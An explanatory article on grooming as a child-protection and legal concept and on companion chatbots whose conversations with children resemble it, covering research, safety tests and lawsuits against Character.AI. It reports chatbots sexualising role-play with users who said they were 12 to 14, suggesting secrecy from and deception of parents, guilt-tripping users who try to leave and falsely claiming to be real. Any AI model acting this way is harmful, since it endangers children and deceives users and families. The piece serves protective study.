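# Grooming as a Child-Protection Concept and Its Application to AI Companion Chatbots

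## What grooming means in child protection and law

A companion chatbot is an AI system designed or used for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship. The user talks to a persona, a character written by the chatbot's company or another user. Some of these conversations with children have turned romantic or sexual. Since 2024, parents, lawyers, researchers and reporters have called this grooming because the conversations seem to follow a familiar sequence, from warmth and constant attention to a closeness that the child hides from other people, and then to sex. In child protection, however, where the term comes from, grooming is something a person does to a child for a purpose.

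In child protection, grooming is a process in which a person builds trust and emotional closeness with a child, and often secrecy, in order to make sexual abuse possible. Online grooming, or cybergrooming, is the same process conducted through digital communication. *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming* (Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic, 2021) traces the term to the early 1980s, when American police noticed that abusers from outside the family were drawn to organisations that serve children, and spent some time preparing their victims before any abuse. Research increased sharply in the 2000s. The wider public mostly learned the word after 2011, when police arrested Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach at Pennsylvania State University.

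### What the offender is trying to achieve

Craven, Brown and Gilchrist (2006) reviewed the existing literature in *Sexual grooming of children* and proposed a definition that later researchers often quote. They describe a groomer as someone who "prepares a child, significant adults and the environment for the abuse of this child". The groomer's goals are to get access to the child, get the child to comply, and keep the child from telling anyone. In the definition's less well-known last sentence, they add that grooming strengthens the offender's own pattern of abuse by supplying excuses for it.

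Offenders groom the adults around a child as well as the child. They are charming and helpful and take on jobs nobody else wants, so parents willingly give them access and the community may side with them if the child later speaks up. Offenders also groom themselves, by coming to believe that the child wanted the abuse or that it did no harm. Craven and colleagues had some reservations about calling this last process grooming and thought another term might fit better.

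Groomers can get children to keep a secret more easily than most adults would guess. Craven and colleagues cite an experiment in which children watched a stranger commit a theft and the stranger asked them not to tell. 82% of the children delayed reporting the theft or never reported it. Children are likely to be at least as willing to keep a secret for an adult they love.

### The stages

Rachel O'Connell, of the Cyberspace Research Unit at the University of Central Lancashire, was among the first to describe how grooming works on the internet. According to the University of Central Lancashire's *Talking the language of on-line abuse* (2003), the press release for her paper, she had spent more than five years studying offenders online. She took the results to the Home Office, the British interior ministry, in July 2003, before Parliament had passed a law on grooming. Whittle, Hamilton-Giachritsis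 and Beech (2014), in *Under His Spell*, and Dolev-Cohen, Yosef and Meiselles (2024), in *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children*, both summarise her five stages:

1. Friendship. The offender gets to know the child and shares personal details, which invites the child to confide in return. This wins attention and some first trust.
2. Relationship. The offender becomes a central figure in the child's life. By now the child has something to lose by breaking off.
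3. Risk assessment. The offender asks about parents and other obstacles, to judge the chance of getting caught. Groomers tend to stop when they believe a parent is around.
4. Exclusivity. The conversation grows more intense, with much talk of mutual trust and of keeping things between the two of them. This cuts the child off from the people he or she might tell.
5. The sexual stage. The offender starts sexual conversation and perhaps an exchange of images, which is what the earlier stages were for. There need not be any meeting, and talk of meeting may itself be part of the fantasy.

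Offenders do not reliably follow this order. Whittle and colleagues report that later research found the process more cyclical than sequential. Schittenhelm, Gámez-Guadix and Wachs (2026) point out in *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents* that some offenders bring up sex very soon after the conversation starts. Kaya and Erdem (2026), in *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents*, cite an analysis of real online conversations in which only some of the offenders used the traditional strategies, while the rest moved more directly to sexual exploitation.

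Whittle and colleagues interviewed eight young victims in England whose groomers had first contacted them when they were 12 to 14. The contact had lasted from ten days to a year and a half. Frequent contact, sometimes through the night, relieved boredom, but it also left them addicted to the contact and more distant from their families. Flattery and help with homework made them feel special and more confident, and secrecy made the relationship seem exclusive. All six girls in the group had at some point thought of the abuser as a boyfriend. The sample was tiny, and professionals had put forward only those they thought could cope with an interview. However, *Online-Initiated Contact and Child Sexual Abuse Severity*, a forensic study from 2026, similarly found that the child saw the perpetrator as a friend or boyfriend in 81.3% of the cases that began online.

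The Sexual Grooming Model, which the American psychologists Georgia Winters and Elizabeth Jeglic proposed in 2017, is the most tested model of in-person grooming. It begins earlier than O'Connell's model and ends later. The offender first selects a victim, often a lonely or poorly supervised child, who is likely to welcome attention and may have nobody to tell. The offender then gains access to the child and isolates them so that there are no witnesses. During trust development, the offender wins the cooperation of the child and often the parents. During desensitisation, the offender introduces sexual talk and touch in steps small enough that none feels like a break with the one before. Maintenance follows the abuse, with the offender using affection, rewards, guilt or threats to keep the child silent and continue the abuse.

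Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020), in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*, asked a panel of experts to assess this model. They collected 77 possible grooming behaviours from 51 articles and books, then wrote to the people who had published on the subject. Of the 44 they could reach, 18 answered. They kept a behaviour if at least 14 of the 18 rated it relevant or very relevant, and 42 behaviours met that threshold. All five stages of the model passed, with 16 or 17 votes each. Every expert rated giving the child attention and being affectionate as relevant, while only three said the same of physical force. Talking to the child on the child's level was excluded because it received 13 votes, one too few.

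The study establishes content validity, meaning that specialists agree the model describes what they call grooming. This is useful but modest evidence, because the raters came from the same literature as the list they were rating, and nobody compared the model with real cases. Winters and colleagues concede that experts may have endorsed what the literature had taught them to expect. They respond that the panel rejected nearly half of the items, which shows that the experts did not approve everything but does not rule out a mistake shared across the field. The study also excluded online grooming, which limits how much anyone can infer from it about a text conversation. Winters and colleagues do not assume that every offender passes through every stage. A parent, for example, already has access to the child. An offender who meets resistance during desensitisation may return to building trust,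 or do both at once.

### Grooming and solicitation

Sexual solicitation is unwanted sexual talk, questions or requests. It can happen once, between strangers, and the person responsible may be another teenager, whereas grooming requires a relationship. In *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse*, Jeglic and Winters (2023) criticize researchers for often using the two terms interchangeably. They cite a survey in which David Finkelhor and colleagues asked 2,639 American adults aged 18 to 29 about their experiences online before they turned 18. Of these, 22.5% reported solicitation and 5.4% reported grooming by an adult.

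Estimates of how common grooming is depend heavily on the questions used. Schittenhelm and colleagues report that most studies of adolescents find rates of cybergrooming between 10% and 20%, usually over a period of up to a year. Their own questionnaire lists strategies such as deception, gift-giving and sexual questions, and covers people whom the respondent believed to be adults with sexual intentions. This method will probably catch cases that a narrower definition leaves out.

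Under the research definition, a romance built up over months is grooming only if someone built it in order to commit abuse. An explicit message in the first minute of a conversation does not fit the definition, although people commonly call both grooming and both can do harm.

### Why there is no agreed definition

Some of the disagreement is about wording. One early definition described grooming as "a course of conduct enacted by a suspected paedophile" that would make a reasonable person worry about any meeting with the child. Craven and colleagues credit this definition to O'Connell, but her university's press release attributes it to the draft legislation. Craven and colleagues disliked the word "paedophile" because it is a clinical diagnosis that does not apply to many offenders. They also thought it led people to look for sinister strangers, when roughly eight in ten victims know their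 abuser.

They preferred a definition by the legal scholar Alisdair Gillespie, in which a would-be abuser befriends a child to win the child's trust and so get the child to "acquiesce to abusive activity". Hamm and McKeever adopted it as recently as 2025, in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, for their work on detecting grooming by computer. But Winters and colleagues, in the 2021 paper on definitions, object to "acquiesce", and to "compliance" in Craven's version, because both words suggest that the child agreed. They add that Craven's wording seems to require grooming other adults, which many offenders never need to do, and does not specify that the abuse is sexual. Their replacement defines grooming as a deceptive process that sexual abusers use to bring about sexual contact with a minor while avoiding detection. It then lists the five stages as things the abuser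 "may" do. They intend the definition only for in-person grooming and say that it needs further validation.

The other difficulty is that most grooming looks like kindness, and better drafting will not fix that. Adults who mean no harm also buy children presents, play games with them, praise them and listen to their troubles. Craven and colleagues write that between the grooming and innocent versions of such behaviour, "the only difference may be the motivation underlying the behaviour." Observers cannot see motivation, so they tend to recognise grooming afterwards. In experiments cited by Winters and colleagues, people who learned that abuse had taken place overestimated how well they could have predicted it. The usual advice to parents is therefore to look for several of these behaviours together, or for acts with no innocent explanation, such as showing pornography to a child.

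### The law in England and elsewhere

Lawmakers had to base grooming offences on something a court could prove. In England and Wales, section 15 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 created the offence of meeting a child following sexual grooming. Section 15A, which came into force in 2017, added the offence of sexual communication with a child.

| | Section 15 | Section 15A |
|---|---|---|
| Offender | Aged 18 or over | Aged 18 or over |
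| Act | After earlier contact, meets the child, or travels or arranges to meet | Communicates with the child; the message is sexual, or is meant to encourage the child to send a sexual one |
| State of mind | Intends to commit a sexual offence during or after the meeting | Communicates intentionally, for the purpose of sexual gratification |
| Child | Under 16, and the offender does not reasonably believe otherwise | Under 16, and the offender does not reasonably believe otherwise |
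| Longest sentence | 10 years | 2 years |

Section 15 has "grooming" in its heading, but the word is not part of the legal test. The prosecution does not have to prove befriending or any stages of grooming, and the earlier messages can be entirely innocent. The offence originally required at least two earlier contacts, and Parliament reduced this to one in 2015. A journey to meet a child becomes a crime because of the intention behind it, and the crime is complete even if the abuse never happens. Punishing people before they have done the harm is controversial in general, but Sorell argues in *On-Line Grooming and Preventive Justice* that it is just in the case of online grooming. The offence also applies offline. Although it came out of a government task force on internet safety, Gardner (2003) called it "technologically neutral" in *The Sexual Offences Bill*, a speech for the children's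 charity Childnet.

Section 15 did not cover an adult who wanted sexual conversation with a child but had no plan to meet them. Another offence in the same Act, causing or inciting a child to engage in sexual activity, covered some of these cases, and section 15A covers more. Under section 15A, a message is sexual if a reasonable person would think it is, regardless of anyone's purpose. Sending even one such message is a crime, but only if the sender's purpose is sexual gratification. In the researchers' terms, section 15A is therefore closer to a law against solicitation than to a law against grooming.

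American federal law instead punishes anyone who knowingly "persuades, induces, entices, or coerces" another person into unlawful sexual activity, or who attempts it, under Section 2422 of the federal criminal code. The clause that Winters and colleagues quote in their validation study concerns people who travel across state or national borders. A separate clause protects anyone under 18 from persuasion by mail or over interstate communications, which include the internet. Prosecutors must prove knowing persuasion towards a sexual act, but they don't have to prove the persuader's own gratification. By 2017, 63 countries had laws related to grooming, according to a count that Winters and colleagues cite, and many of those laws dealt only with online conduct.

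### Conduct, perpetrator, purpose and victim

These definitions and statutes differ a good deal, but they all concern the same four things, and a chatbot might match one of the four without matching the rest.

Conduct is the element of grooming that leaves a record. A transcript can show trust-building, isolation, secrecy and sexualisation. Jeglic and Winters note that several of the 42 behaviours in the Sexual Grooming Model can be carried out over text, including frequent affectionate contact and sexual jokes. Others require physical presence.

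In every definition above, the perpetrator is a person. English law also requires the perpetrator to be an adult, which excludes both software and people under 18. The researchers are less strict about age, and one offender in the study by Whittle and colleagues was 17. An adult who uses a chatbot to help groom a child is still a human groomer, and the four parts apply to that adult as usual.

Purpose separates grooming from kindness, but researchers are unsure how definite that purpose has to be. Winters and colleagues advise against defining grooming as a fully conscious process because there is not enough evidence that it always is. An offender may pick out a vulnerable child without knowing why, or may not recognise a sexual motive until shortly before the abuse. Craven and colleagues likewise describe offenders who drift towards children through a series of seemingly unimportant decisions.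 A groomer therefore need not have a plan, but in all of these cases there is still a person with a sexual interest, whether or not they admit it to themselves.

The victim is a child, under 16 for the English offences and under 18 for the American one. It makes no legal difference if the child considers the relationship a romance. However, the grooming conversations in the dataset that Hamm and McKeever used, like those in most research on automatic detection, involve adults who posed as minors to catch offenders. Researchers who study companion chatbots through accounts on which an adult pretends to be a child likewise can record the conduct but not its effect on a child.

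## How companion chatbots produce conversations that resemble grooming

A human groomer befriends a child in order to abuse them. A companion chatbot can produce a similar conversation one message at a time, without a plan for where it will end. The causes are ordinary product features, most of which exist for reasons unrelated to children.

### Romance and the adult role

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers train to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of human writing. Some of that writing is romance fiction, in which two people typically meet, confide in each other, decide that nobody else would understand, and have sex. A model that has learned this pattern tends to continue a warm conversation the same way.

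Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't say how much romance fiction a particular companion has learned from, but the style of its output can be a clue. In 2025 the American advocacy group ParentsTogether Action tested Character.AI, a platform where users write the characters, and published the results as *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who advised on the test, noticed that the transcripts were full of intense stares, bitten lips and pounding hearts. These are stock phrases in romance novels and fan fiction but are rare in texts between people.

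The persona sets the chatbot's role in the romance. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of the usual set-up, in which the model receives the conversation so far and a "character card" with a name, a personality and a relationship to the user, then writes the next reply. If the card describes a 34-year-old teacher, the chatbot has an adult role before the child types anything. When the child gives her age, this adds a line to the conversation but doesn't change the card. The role also seems to affect how safe the replies are. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) cites an audit of character platforms by Wei and colleagues, who found that unsafe replies varied with the character's demographics.

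Almost anyone can write such a card. When ParentsTogether Action's researchers published their own character on Character.AI, other users could use it immediately, with no sign of a safety review.

### Pleasing the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and please its user, and training on human approval strengthens it. In a romantic conversation, it leads the model to build each message on whatever the user has already accepted. A curious or polite child may not object to a compliment, so the next message is a little warmer. Winters and Jeglic's desensitisation stage also proceeds by small steps, but the offender watches the child's reaction and adjusts in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot may adjust to the child's reactions without having any goal beyond that.

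Companion chatbots have also continued sexual behaviour after users told them to stop, so sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of the companion app Replika, written between 2017 and 2023. They narrowed these to 35,105 negative reviews, used a language model to find complaints of sexual harassment, and checked the results by hand, which left 800 reviews. In 177 of these, users complained of persistent sexual behaviour, often after they had objected. Another 85 described controls that failed, such as downvotes, the word "stop", or a setting meant to make the chatbot act as a friend or brother.

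Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that Replika's tuning may be at fault. Its developers had adjusted a model using feedback from users, who were mostly young men, and earlier research found this group more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. A model tuned to please them could be relentlessly sexual with everyone else, because it would be sycophantic towards the users who gave the feedback rather than the person typing.

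A simpler explanation is the company's financial incentive. In 93 reviews, users described a chatbot that began a romantic or sexual exchange and then showed them an offer for a paid subscription. Complaints also rose and fell with the company's decisions. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and peaked that December at just under 3% of the month's reviews. They fell after Italy's data protection authority intervened and the company restricted erotic role-play. Press coverage was also changing and can prompt complaints, but the company evidently had considerable control over the chatbot's behaviour.

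These reviews do not measure the grooming of children. Only 21 of the 800 reviewers said they were minors, nobody could verify their ages, and unhappy users are more likely to write reviews. Most of what the reviewers describe is also closer to solicitation than to grooming, because they didn't want it and in 79 cases it started very early in the conversation. A human groomer who behaved this way would put most children off, and the self-described minors mostly wrote of disgust.

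### Keeping the user in the conversation

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and revenue from all three tends to grow with the time people spend on the apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five popular apps, found many manipulative interface designs and game-like features, alongside erotic content.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They had another model, GPT-4o, play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then send a goodbye. They ran 200 of these conversations on each of six apps, and two people classified the companions' replies to the goodbyes.

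| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app. The rate across all 1,200 farewells is 31%. The most common tactic was to make the user feel they were leaving too soon. Chatbots also hinted at something the user would miss, claimed to need the user, or role-played holding the user back.

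These replies keep people chatting, at least for a minute or two. In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, those who got a neutral goodbye sent 0.23 further messages on average, while those whose chatbot said it had "one more thing" to tell them sent 3.6. People stayed out of curiosity and, with the pushier replies, also out of anger, while enjoyment explained none of the effect. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving.

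In O'Connell's account of grooming, the child comes to have something to lose by breaking off, and a chatbot reply that makes leaving feel unkind similarly gives the user a reason to stay. But the chatbot didn't need a relationship to do this, since in a further experiment the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues tested adults and counted ways of delaying a goodbye. They did not measure the grooming of children. They also leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions, optimisation or a side effect of tuning. A companion chatbot can do without these tactics, as Flourish does.

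Some apps also contact users who have left. In the Character.AI test, many characters messaged the researchers' accounts during breaks, and all the adult researchers reported some compulsion to continue longer than they intended.

### What filters miss

Companies usually put filters around the model to block forbidden content. A filter that scores each message separately will catch an explicit sentence but pass a compliment, a shared secret and an invitation to stay after class. Gradual escalation gets past both such a filter and a child because no single step seems objectionable on its own.

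In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and experts in developmental psychology extracts from young people's real chats on Character.AI. The parents tended to flag single events, such as a flirtatious remark, while the experts looked for patterns over time. Both groups raised grooming-like language as a risk.

Filters can miss manipulation and control even when they are given the whole conversation, because they haven't learned to recognize these harms. Liao and colleagues gave existing filters the dialogue so far and had them classify the companion's latest reply. Two widely used filters, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, scored zero out of 100 on both manipulation and control, even with a policy covering these harms. A filter that the researchers trained on companion conversations that had gone wrong scored 46 on manipulation and 78 on control,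 although they tested it on conversations of the same kind as its training data.

### The test of Character.AI

ParentsTogether Action ran its test with another advocacy group, Heat Initiative, and published the results in September 2025. Adult researchers opened child accounts for five invented users aged 12 to 15, each with a short biography. One 13-year-old was autistic, depressed and often lonely. A 14-year-old had just moved to a new state and had no friends there.

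For each child, the researchers chose ten characters who would appeal to someone of that age and already had at least 5,000 interactions with users. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five minutes. The 12-year-old's account was registered as 13, the youngest age the site allowed, but she told every character she was 12. The researchers then dropped the characters that gave dull or repetitive answers and held longer conversations, of 30 to 60 minutes, with the remaining 26. Over about 50 hours of conversation in total, they counted every response that contained something harmful.

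| Category | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |
| Total | 669 |

This is roughly one harmful response every four and a half minutes. All the conversations in the grooming category were with characters with adult personas.

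The figure of 296 counts messages, so a single long romantic scene can supply dozens. The category is broad enough to include flirting, excessive praise, cuddling and picking someone up, as well as simulated sexual activity. But it leaves out some behaviour that child-protection specialists would recognise as part of grooming, such as undermining a child's trust in her parents, which the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The figure is therefore too high or too low depending on its use, and it can't be compared with rates of grooming by people.

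### One conversation set against the stages

In one transcript, the 12-year-old, Olivia, talks to a chatbot playing an art teacher who gives his age as 34. After a short scene in class, a notification in his name offers her a one-to-one lesson. He says he will show her his own art if she promises not to tell her classmates. In his office, with the door closed, he calls her by a pet name, swears her to secrecy and confesses to romantic thoughts about someone at the school. Olivia guesses that he means her, and he admits it. She says she feels the same. He concedes that a romance would be inappropriate, but it continues until the chatbot begins a sexual scene, which the filter blocks. After Olivia stops replying, several emails prompt her to come back.

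| O'Connell's stage | In this conversation |
|---|---|
| Friendship | Present but brief: the lesson, his art, the pet name |
| Relationship | Mostly ready-made: the story begins with a teacher she admires |
| Risk assessment | Missing: he asks nothing about her parents or who might see the messages |
| Exclusivity | Present: a closed office and two promises of secrecy |
| Sexual stage | Begun, then blocked by the filter |

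Praise appears in other conversations from the test but is scarce here. Olivia compliments the teacher's art, and the closest he comes to complimenting her is calling her classmates "bratty". Nobody selected Olivia as a victim, because the tester chose the teacher. The emails afterwards look a little like the maintenance stage, but they only ask her to return, whereas a groomer at that stage also needs the child to keep quiet. Olivia also takes several of the steps herself. She guesses the secret, declares her feelings, and later offers to change schools so that they can be together.

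Another of Olivia's conversations seems more calculated. A chatbot playing a 21-year-old artist tells her that the difference in their ages doesn't matter. When the filter blocks one of his messages, he presses her to continue in a "private chat" and tells her how to find it in her browser. ParentsTogether Action compares this to the way predators move children from a public site to a secret channel, and asks whether the training data included predatory conversations. It might have, but the chat was already private, so the request could not serve the purpose it serves for a groomer. The chatbot could also have picked up the line from ordinary online flirtations.

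Other transcripts have similar lapses. An 18-year-old boyfriend character, told that the user was 14, replied as if they were a year apart. An adult stepsister character lost track of being an adult until the tester reminded her. Human groomers, by contrast, keep careful track of a child's age because it is the reason they have to hide. One of the platform's filters made the problem worse by stopping the 13-year-old from typing her age when a therapist character asked for it.

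The boyfriend character comes closest to dealing with obstacles as a groomer would. When the tester, posing as a 14-year-old, worried that the parents would disapprove, the character suggested secrecy. When the tester wished that the parents would go away for a weekend, the character offered a plan to trick them into leaving. The tester brought up the parents both times, but the chatbot introduced the idea of deceiving them.

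The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics deliberately to see how a character would respond, which limits what the test can show, because a real child might have changed the subject or left. They probably also raised the count by keeping the livelier characters for the longer conversations. Both sponsors wanted Character.AI restricted to adults. The researchers didn't use a validated grooming scale or a comparison group of adult accounts. The missing comparison group matters a good deal for the analogy with grooming, because if adults get the same treatment, the chatbots were failing to make an exception for children rather than seeking them out.

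The filters blocked some sexual acts, but a sexual scene got through in at least one conversation with a 14-year-old persona. ParentsTogether Action published the full transcripts, so readers can check its categories themselves. A few conversations are enough to show that a chatbot could be told it was talking to a 12-year-old and carry on a romance with her. Finding out how often this happens to real children would require a different study.

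### Tests from 2026

The newer tests don't repeat this one, so they can't show a trend on Character.AI. Repeating it on the same terms would be difficult because the company announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from its chatbots, according to a New York Times report cited in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026).

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose chatbots, using another model to play teenagers aged 13 to 17 in scenarios written by clinicians. The chatbots failed to respect the romantic or sexual boundary in 26% of the cases that tested it. The researchers then added a hidden instruction that identified the user as a teenager and told the chatbots, among other things, to avoid romantic role-play. These failures fell to 5%. Failures over emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies only partly met the standard.

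The same study offers some support for the idea that these systems follow the user's lead. When the simulated teenager turned down help from other people, failures over emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the instruction and by 1.6 points with it. Character.AI had Olivia's age from both her account and her messages, but the romance still went ahead. Telling a model what to do about a user's age may matter more than telling it the age.

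The tests by Liao and colleagues are closer to companion apps, because all ten models played a companion character. They covered 13 kinds of harm, including sexual misconduct. The simulated users had instructions to apply pressure, which raises the rates of unsafe conversations. On average, 9.8% of one-exchange conversations were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-exchange conversations. The first reply was unsafe in only 16% of the unsafe seven-exchange conversations, so a test of opening messages would have missed most of the failures. The models differed widely at seven exchanges, with GPT-5.6 Luna unsafe in about 5% of conversations and Qwen3-32B, an older open model, in 58%.

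Some current models can therefore stay within limits much more reliably than others, and a plain instruction helps. But somebody at the company has to choose the model, write the instruction and check the results. In March 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that two companion services, Nomi and Chub AI, had no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators (*eSafety report shows AI companions are putting children at risk*).

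## The accusation in lawsuits and in reporting on Meta

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide after ten months of talking to characters on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had recently made a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehire the founders. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar suits. All of these suits ended in settlements, so their claims about real children remain allegations.

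### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia (2024), in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium*, alleges that the defendants knew, or should have known, that children like Sewell would be "groomed into sexually compromising situations". The phrase does not identify the groomer. It presents the defendants as people who should have seen the danger, like a school that ignored warnings about one of its teachers. A little later, Garcia goes further and accuses them of abusing children themselves, "as a matter of product design".

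The word "grooming" supports a civil claim of negligence per se, in which breaking a protective law itself counts as failing to take reasonable care. In an ordinary negligence case, the two sides argue about how careful a reasonable company would have been. Garcia's lawyers wanted to settle that question by showing that the conversations broke laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors.

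Some of the alleged facts resemble grooming. Sewell talked mostly to characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, and several conversations were romantic or sexual. One character asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her. He spent more time alone in his room and left the basketball team. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In O'Connell's terms, this is a central relationship followed by exclusivity. But the character expressed jealousy of rivals, while a groomer is usually more worried about parents.

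In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which claims in an amended version of the complaint could go ahead (*Order*, 2025). At this stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The word "grooming" does not appear in her order.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence per se | Goes ahead | Neither side properly argued whether the chats simulated sexual activity |
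| Negligence | Goes ahead | Releasing the app allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Product liability | Goes ahead for design defects only | Ideas and expressions in the app are not a product |
| Deceptive trade practices | Goes ahead | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | No physical contact, and the conduct was not aimed at Garcia or done in her presence |

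The negligence per se claim survived on weak grounds. By now it rested on a Florida statute that prohibits intentionally simulating sexual activity live over the internet when the person doing so knows or should know that a child under 16 is watching. The defendants argued that the complaint described no such act. Conway quoted two of the messages, noted that both sides had offered only conclusory statements about whether such messages count, and allowed the claim to proceed. She did not find that a chatbot's messages break this law, and she did not discuss who the "person" doing the simulating would be. The statute also does not address trust or secrecy, so even a complete victory under it would have established an unlawful sexual display to a child, not grooming.

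The product liability ruling probably mattered more. Garcia complained about the sexual content of the conversations, but also about the lack of age checks, the chatbots' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and allowed the claims to the extent that they concerned the design. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness or the intent to abuse a child that separates grooming from kindness.

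JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that strict liability for AI would discourage systems that do more good than harm, because courts see the injuries and overlook the scattered benefits.

The dismissed claim shows that older law fits these cases poorly. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact before they find conduct outrageous enough to support such a claim, and a chatbot can't make physical contact. Conway also cited a case in which parents who discovered that someone had sexually abused their daughter could not recover for their own distress because they had not been present during the abuse.

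JURIST reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and those of the other families. The court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement. The grooming accusation had not gone to trial, and no court in that case took it further than Conway's provisional rulings.

### The defences

Character.AI's main defence was free speech. It argued that users have a right to receive what its characters write, and compared the characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which American courts protect as expression. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that they are. The developers' lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according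 to the Free Speech Center.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by an American free-speech group, calls Conway's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. Conway herself cites cases that support the historical point, in which courts refused to treat the ideas in video games or *Dungeons & Dragons* as defective products. However, those games didn't generate new material for one particular child after learning the child's age. If courts eventually hold that chatbot output is speech, they will still have to decide whether that difference matters.

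The company has also said that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so through notices in the chats. Garcia replies that the characters contradicted those notices by insisting they were real, and Conway thought this enough to let the deception claim continue. The notices are a defense only against that claim, because a child who knows that an art teacher is made up may still learn from him that adults and children can have secret romances.

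Users write many of the characters, and section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Garcia's lawyers tried to preempt this defense by pleading that the company creates the content itself, and that even custom characters depend mostly on its model and training data. This seems right, since the company's model writes every reply. Conway's order does not address section 230.

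Character.AI also said, soon after the suit began, that Sewell had rewritten some of the characters' replies and that the most graphic passages were his. A trial would have had to establish who wrote which passages. If the company's account is true, it weakens the claim that the chatbot led him into explicit material, but it does much less to explain why a 14-year-old could carry on the romance at all.

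After the Texas families sued, Google told Futurism that it and Character.AI were "completely separate" companies. Conway nonetheless let Garcia's claims against Google proceed, because Google had allegedly supplied technology and computing tailored to Character.AI's needs, and because Google's own researchers had warned about the dangers of such chatbots.

### How later cases use the word

Two families filed the Texas suit in December 2024. One of the children was a girl who started using Character.AI at nine, after another child introduced her to it. According to the suit, the chatbots exposed her to "hypersexualized interactions", and over the next two years she developed sexualised behaviour too early. The families' lawyers argued that the chatbots' behaviour reflected known "patterns of grooming", such as desensitising a victim to "violent actions or sexual behavior".

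Here "grooming" describes a pattern in the conversations, so the lawyers don't need to identify anyone with a sexual purpose. They also stretch the term to cover getting a child used to violence, which is a separate harm. In Winters and Jeglic's model, desensitisation prepares a child for sexual abuse. The girl's alleged injury is closer to what the word normally covers, although early exposure to sexual material can cause it without any relationship.

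Parents have used the word more directly outside court. In September 2025, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots had sexually groomed her son, which identified the chatbot itself as the groomer. A mother from Texas who testified as Jane Doe spoke of sexual exploitation and manipulation. Witnesses at a hearing don't have to match their words to the legal elements of a claim, and Garcia was describing what she saw when she read the messages. Such testimony is good evidence of how the conversations look to a parent, but little evidence of whether a court would agree.

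In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and both founders. WKMS (2026), a Kentucky public radio station, reported that Attorney General Russell Coleman accuses the platform of exposing minors to "sexual conduct and/or exploitation" and of encouraging isolation and psychological manipulation. Coleman said that children had "fallen prey" to the technology.

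That is the language of predators, but Kentucky's legal theory is about what Character.AI told its customers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state says the company misled parents and minors by presenting the service as safe and suitable for minors, and by not disclosing that chatbots could assure children they were real. The state wants an injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. Under this theory, Kentucky can win by showing that the product was unsafe and that the company said otherwise. In *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters on a new filing in October 2026 that focused on self-harm, in which the state alleged that chatbots sometimes advised users to cut or starve themselves.

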